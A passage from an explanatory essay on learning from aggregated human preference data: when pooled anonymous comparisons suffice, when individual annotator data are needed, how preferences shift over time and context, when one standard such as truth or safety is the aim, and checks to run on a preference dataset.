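The method keeps only the pairs on which all types agree. The three types who judged summaries had gaps of −3, 1 and 1 between medium and long summaries, so they unanimously pick medium 2.5% of the time and long 6.9% of the time. The log of the ratio of these figures is −1, the sum of the three gaps, and dividing by three gives the average gap of −0.33. Unanimous choices correctly favour long summaries, while the pooled choices slightly favoured medium ones. But the types are unanimous only 9% of the time, so the method discards the other 91% of cases.

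Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, a loss that trains the policy directly, as DPO's does, can reliably find the best policy for the average reward only if it ignores every pair on which anyone dissents. With ten types who are all close to undecided, that would leave about one pair in 500. In their own test, they redrew the choices of three simulated types until all three agreed. DPO's agreement with the average reward rose from 67.4% to 71.7% of test pairs, but real annotators wouldn't keep answering until they reached a consensus.

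They recommend fitting a separate reward model for each type, averaging the rewards, relabelling the dataset with the result and then training on it as usual. This uses all the data but requires training and storing several models. That efficiency with data is a good reason to model groups of people even when everyone will get the same assistant. By the strict definition, though, the separate models are desirable but not necessary, because the wasteful method would also reach the same result with enough data.

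### Serving one given person

Anonymous data may still be enough to make an assistant suit Ana in particular if they include facts about the annotators. A model can learn what people who share Ana's age and profession, or who ask similar questions, tend to prefer. If people who match on these facts also have the same preferences, the group's results apply to her. This is conditional equivalence, which Adolf and Fried treat as a matter of degree.

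Modelling a person's preferences requires that person's own data when large differences remain among people with the same recorded characteristics. Suppose Ana and Ben share every recorded characteristic, but one likes long answers and the other likes short ones. Swapping their preferences would leave the anonymous data unchanged, so no one could tell from those data which of them likes long answers.

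Recorded facts about people will often fail to explain the differences between them. Raj found that demographics barely predicted how PRISM participants used the rating scale, though they may predict taste better. In the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, most of the disagreement over the most evenly split pair came from lasting differences between people, but the study doesn't show how much of that disagreement participants' backgrounds could have explained.

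The assistant needs some of Ana's data here, but it doesn't need a model fitted to them alone. If she has supplied only a few comparisons, partial pooling will usually serve her better than such a model. If she has supplied none, even a perfect record of everyone else's preferences can't make up for that, and the assistant has to ask her or start from a default.

The differences also have to affect the decision. If everyone who resembles Ana prefers the same response and they differ only in how strongly, knowing exactly how strongly she prefers it won't change which response she should get. It might still matter when the assistant has to weigh that preference against another one.

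### How a person's preferences shift

Anonymous data collected in March and September can show that the share choosing A fell from 60% to 50%, but not whether a tenth of the population switched from A to B, everyone became slightly less keen on A, or many people moved in both directions. If the share stayed at 50%, everyone might have kept their view or everyone might have reversed it.

Comparing one answer in March with one in September from the same people would largely separate these cases for the population. A developer would still learn little about Ana, since one changed answer could be a slip. To learn how one person's preferences change, a developer needs to measure that person on more than one occasion, several times on each.

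The same is true of the effects of context. If a developer randomly assigns instructions that stress either safety or helpfulness, it can use pooled choices to estimate the average effect on the share choosing the cautious answer, but not Ben's shift from 90% to 60%. Even with 25 of Ben's choices under each set of instructions, the estimated difference of 30 points would have a margin of error of about 23 points.

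The spacing of the measurements also matters. Adolf and Fried warn that psychological data can contain one effect within days and another between days, and that mixing them misdescribes both. An annotator might want shorter answers each evening while coming to prefer longer ones over several months. A model that ignored the dates and times might show no change.

### When one standard is the aim

A reward model that matches no individual isn't defective if it wasn't meant to match individuals. Shirali and colleagues mention truth and safety as cases where a broadly accepted standard may matter more than individual preferences.

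If three in ten annotators prefer an answer with the wrong boiling point for ethanol, their choices are errors, and a reward model should not learn to give them that answer. Annotator identities can still help, since someone who is often wrong should get less weight, but the aim is to estimate the fact rather than each person's taste. A pooled model that doesn't match individual annotators is therefore not defective here, as long as it matches the facts.

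Safety rules are similar. A rule against explaining how to make a nerve agent applies equally to users who would welcome the explanation. The annotators' job is to judge whether a response breaks the rule, so their disagreement may show that the rule is vague, but it isn't a reason to give each of them a different rule. Their pooled preferences shouldn't replace the rule either, since most annotators might prefer a response that breaks it.

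In public decisions, people may legitimately want different things and still need one outcome. A city that sets the default tone of its housing-advice chatbot needs a fair procedure, and a vote can be fair even if the result is nobody's favourite. But a pooled reward model is a particular voting rule, close to a Borda count, and the city should choose it deliberately. If the city wants the highest average reward instead, it still needs linked labels, response times or an assumption like symmetry. Shirali and colleagues regard the choice of rule as a social and political question. They also advise against treating a trained policy as a representation of what the population wants, even when the aggregation is appropriate and the estimates are sound.

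### Checks to run on a preference dataset

The most informative check compares two rates of disagreement. A pair that splits evenly could come from people who all waver, from two firmly opposed camps, or from people with no preference whom the interface forced to choose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases, which call for different responses: averaging out the noise, personalising, or asking a better question. Repeated answers from the same annotators measure the lasting disagreement, and an option to abstain measures how many people have no preference. Separating all three cases takes both. The identity behind the first measurement is

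(disagreement between two people) − (disagreement between one person's two answers) = 2 × variance of people's probabilities.

Subtracting the rate at which annotators disagree with themselves from the rate at which they disagree with each other gives 50 points for two firmly opposed camps of equal size (50% − 0%) and zero for people who are all equally undecided (50% − 50%). Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on artificial data, but this comparison is easy to make on any dataset where several annotators judged some of the same items and some annotators judged an item twice. About 300 repeats, each from a different annotator, would estimate a self-disagreement rate of 25% to within 5 points.

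Before deciding whether to model individuals, a developer could check the following:

- Does each comparison carry a code for the annotator and a time? Without the codes, the data support claims about shares of choices and little else.
- Do a few annotators supply most of the comparisons?
- On the same pairs, how much more often do two people disagree than one person does with themselves?
- How often do people abstain or declare a tie when the interface lets them?
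- Once the model includes the recorded facts about annotators and their prompts, do one person's answers still resemble each other more than those of two similar people?
- Are the remaining differences large enough to change which response some people should get?
- Do answers given weeks apart differ more often than answers given in the same session?
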